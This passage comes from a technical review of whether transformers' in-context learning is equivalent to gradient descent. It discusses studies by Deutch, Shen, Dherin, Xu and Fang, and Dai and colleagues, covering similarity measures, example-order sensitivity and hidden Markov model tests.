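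*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports a flaw in the measure. The measure rescales every output to length 1 before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose two unrelated random changes each have three times the squared length of the original output. Both new outputs are then about twice as long as the original, so rescaling halves the original's contribution to each. Both measured changes therefore point partly away from the original, which gives them a cosine of 0.25 with each other, higher than either of the reported averages. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average fell to 0.10.

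A transformer with random weights cannot learn in context, yet its average similarity across five tasks was 0.09, the same as the trained model's. On a corrected measure based on attention scores, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, but the untrained model scored slightly higher on two of the five tasks.

Fine-tuning also differs from prompting in how information flows, because the gradient for one layer depends on all the later layers, while a forward pass gives each layer access only to earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer separately, using that layer's own prediction of the next token. Average similarity across all six tasks rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. They caution that the larger gradients in this version may explain the increase.

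### Possible weights and learned weights

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) separates two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights from ordinary pretraining make the two equivalent for every well-defined task. The regression experiments support the first hypothesis. The networks in those experiments were trained on the same kind of prompt they were tested on, whereas language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text.

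Shen, Mishra and Khashabi also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. At LLaMA's token size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because a change of coordinates can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one without changing what the layer computes.

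Their behavioural tests are more informative. They prompted the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with one to eight examples from four classification tasks and compared the results with those of fine-tuning on the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one layer, for 200 passes through the examples. In the main comparison, on news topics, the ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

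Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 examples raised them to 65–75%, comparable to prompting with only a few examples. Prompting therefore seems to draw on knowledge the model already has, which eight examples could not supply.

These results are evidence against implicit fine-tuning of the whole model, but weaker evidence against a gradient step on a small linear model inside the network. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi acknowledge that they could not search every subset of weights for such a model, and 200 passes of fine-tuning poorly approximate the few steps that a forward pass could take.

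### Why the order of examples matters

A full-batch gradient step computes the contributions of all examples at the same starting weights and adds them up, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Suppose two examples both have an input of 1, with labels of 2 and 4. From a weight of zero, one step of size 0.5 on the average risk gives a weight of 1.5 in either order. Taking a separate step for each example gives 2.5 if the label 4 comes last and 2 if the label 2 comes last.

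Shen, Mishra and Khashabi point out that any algorithm equivalent to in-context learning must respond to reordered examples in the same way. They gave LLaMA eight news examples in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than full-batch gradient descent, and also more sensitive than stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

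LLaMA's sensitivity to the order of its examples rules out a full-batch step as a complete description of what the model does, but it doesn't rule out gradient steps altogether. As Deutch and colleagues note, gradient descent that processes examples one at a time depends on their order, and Dai, Sun and colleagues had used that kind. A causal mask can also make the result depend on order. In the masked stacks that Ding and colleagues analysed, every layer takes a gradient step, yet the result increasingly favours the last example. A transformer built entirely from gradient steps can therefore be sensitive to order, though nobody has shown that this explains how sensitive LLaMA is.

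### A narrower version of the hypothesis

Regression on the examples alone cannot solve many few-shot prompts. In the GPT-3 paper, for instance, the example that translates "sea otter" into French contains no information about the French word for "cheese".

The best reply is that the gradient step could act on features the network learned during pretraining. Suppose the network represents the French and German translations of each word as separate features. A step fitted to the sea otter example would give more weight to the French feature, and the model's stored vocabulary would supply "fromage". This would explain why a few examples are enough. The idea also fits the nonlinear regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, in which attention took a gradient step on a linear model of learned features. Deutch and colleagues do not rule out a weaker correspondence between in-context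 learning and gradient descent.

However, the reply needs evidence that identifies the features, the loss and the step in a trained language model. Outputs similar to those of gradient descent are not enough, because the Bayesian account also predicts that examples will shift the model towards the right task. There is still no convincing evidence that language models perform gradient descent in their activations.

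### Theoretical and experimental work since 2025

The theorem of Dherin and colleagues applies to more realistic architectures and prompts than the regression results, and it does not assume independent examples. Let $a$ be the attention output for the query alone and $a_C$ the output with the prompt. Removing the prompt and changing the next layer's weight matrix $W$ by

$$\Delta W=\frac{W\,(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

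leaves the block's output unchanged. In one dimension, with $W=5$, suppose the prompt moves the attention output from 2 to 3. The required change is 2.5, because $7.5\times2$ equals $5\times3$. For another query, the prompt might move the output from 1 to 3, which requires a change of 10.

The change in weights thus depends on the query, whereas ordinary fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later queries. Dherin and colleagues checked the formula on a small transformer trained on linear regression with independent inputs. The loss was practically the same with the prompt as with the altered weights, as the identity implies.

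Naim and colleagues used only independent examples, so dependence between examples cannot explain why their transformers failed on unfamiliar scales. When they multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor, the transformers' predictions grew more slowly than the labels. Attention also narrowed when the query was outside the training range. With queries from a range nine times as wide, the average first-layer head effectively used about 1.8 tokens. Making attention less concentrated, during or after training, did not fix the problem.

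These networks were small and trained only on numerical functions, so the failure may not carry over to language models. The cap on large outputs, for example, would not necessarily limit a language model, which can write a large number digit by digit. More generally, near-perfect predictions on prompts like those in training do not show that a network has learned a general regression algorithm.

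Xu and Fang's softmax result, which allows dependence between tokens, is part of a covariance-readout account, in which attention over a long context depends on past tokens only through their covariance. They extend this account to deep networks and conclude that the final activation comes to depend only on the current token and fixed statistics of the process. Generated text then approaches a first-order Markov chain. They offer this as an explanation for why language models sometimes repeat themselves.

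A language model that always worked in this limit would predict ordinary text badly. Even in the example with two urns and occasional switches, the best forecast depends on the order of the earlier balls as well as the last colour. The bound on the speed of convergence holds only if the attention scores have a variance of at most 1. With 1,000 tokens and Gaussian scores of variance 1, the best match typically receives only about 1.5% of the attention. The bound therefore does not cover heads that pick out a single earlier token, such as induction heads. Xu and Fang acknowledge that real prompts may not be stationary, especially across the turns of a conversation.

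### Few-shot prompts and running text

Few-shot prompts are the closest language models come to the regression setting. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi sampled their examples at random from labelled datasets. Dai, Sun and colleagues also sampled at random, but they tried seven selections and kept the one that worked best. Such examples are nearly independent given the task. Independence is less plausible if a user pastes in consecutive rows of a table or several emails from one conversation.

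Even when the examples are chosen at random, only whole examples are independent. The words within a review depend on each other, so the network would have to condense each review and its label into a few tokens before treating them as one regression example. The causal mask creates further dependence because, after the first attention layer, the tokens of a later example can contain information from earlier ones, even if the texts are unrelated.

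Running text is not divided into separate examples, so the results on autoregressive sequences and latent states are more relevant to language models than those on independent pairs. However, the sequence and latent-state results cover linear systems and small hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than text.

Language models learn mostly from running text, so an in-context optimiser that emerged from predicting text would have to carry over to the lists of examples in few-shot prompts. In experiments by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, this transfer was imperfect, apparently because the networks also paired each label with the unrelated input after it.

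### Tests with controlled dependence

Hidden Markov models let researchers control dependence when testing a real language model. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 hidden Markov models, without further training. They varied the mixing rate, the factor by which the influence of the current hidden state shrinks at each step. The influence halves with every token at a rate of 0.5, and about every 69 tokens at 0.99.

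When the process was fairly predictable and mixed quickly, the models' accuracy approached that of an algorithm given the true probabilities. At similar levels of randomness, the models needed much longer prompts when mixing was slower. Part of this delay is not specific to language models. The guarantee that Dai, Gao and colleagues derive for a standard statistical method requires a sequence 50 times as long at a rate of 0.99 as at 0.5, all else equal.

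The closest thing to a direct test of the mechanism is a follow-up by Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They tested 12 pretrained models with up to eight billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models, varying both the mixing rate and how clearly the tokens reveal the state. They then measured how closely the models' forecasts matched those of several algorithms:

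- window regression on the last few tokens, fitted by gradient descent or ridge regression;
- a nonlinear version with a separate coefficient for every combination of recent tokens;
- a spectral method, which estimates the frequencies of pairs and triples of tokens and uses them to update a belief after each token;
- the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the transition and emission probabilities directly.

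No algorithm matched the language models in every setting and at every context length. Dai, Gao and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch because it performed too well on short sequences, but the other three algorithms remained plausible. They also intervened on the activations and found low-dimensional representations that affected the forecasts and differed between types of hidden Markov model. Some information that a probe could decode from early layers had no effect on later computation.

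This is evidence against a single algorithm for all dependent sequences, but gradient descent may still play a part in some of them. Gradient descent and ridge regression can fit the same window model, so a close match with window regression does not show how the network computes the fit.

Neither study varied the dependence between examples in a few-shot prompt. No published experiment on a large pretrained model appears to hold the task fixed, change only the correlation between examples, and compare the predictions with those of a gradient step. Such an experiment could distinguish a single gradient step from least squares, because correlated inputs can reduce the accuracy of a single step much more than that of least squares.
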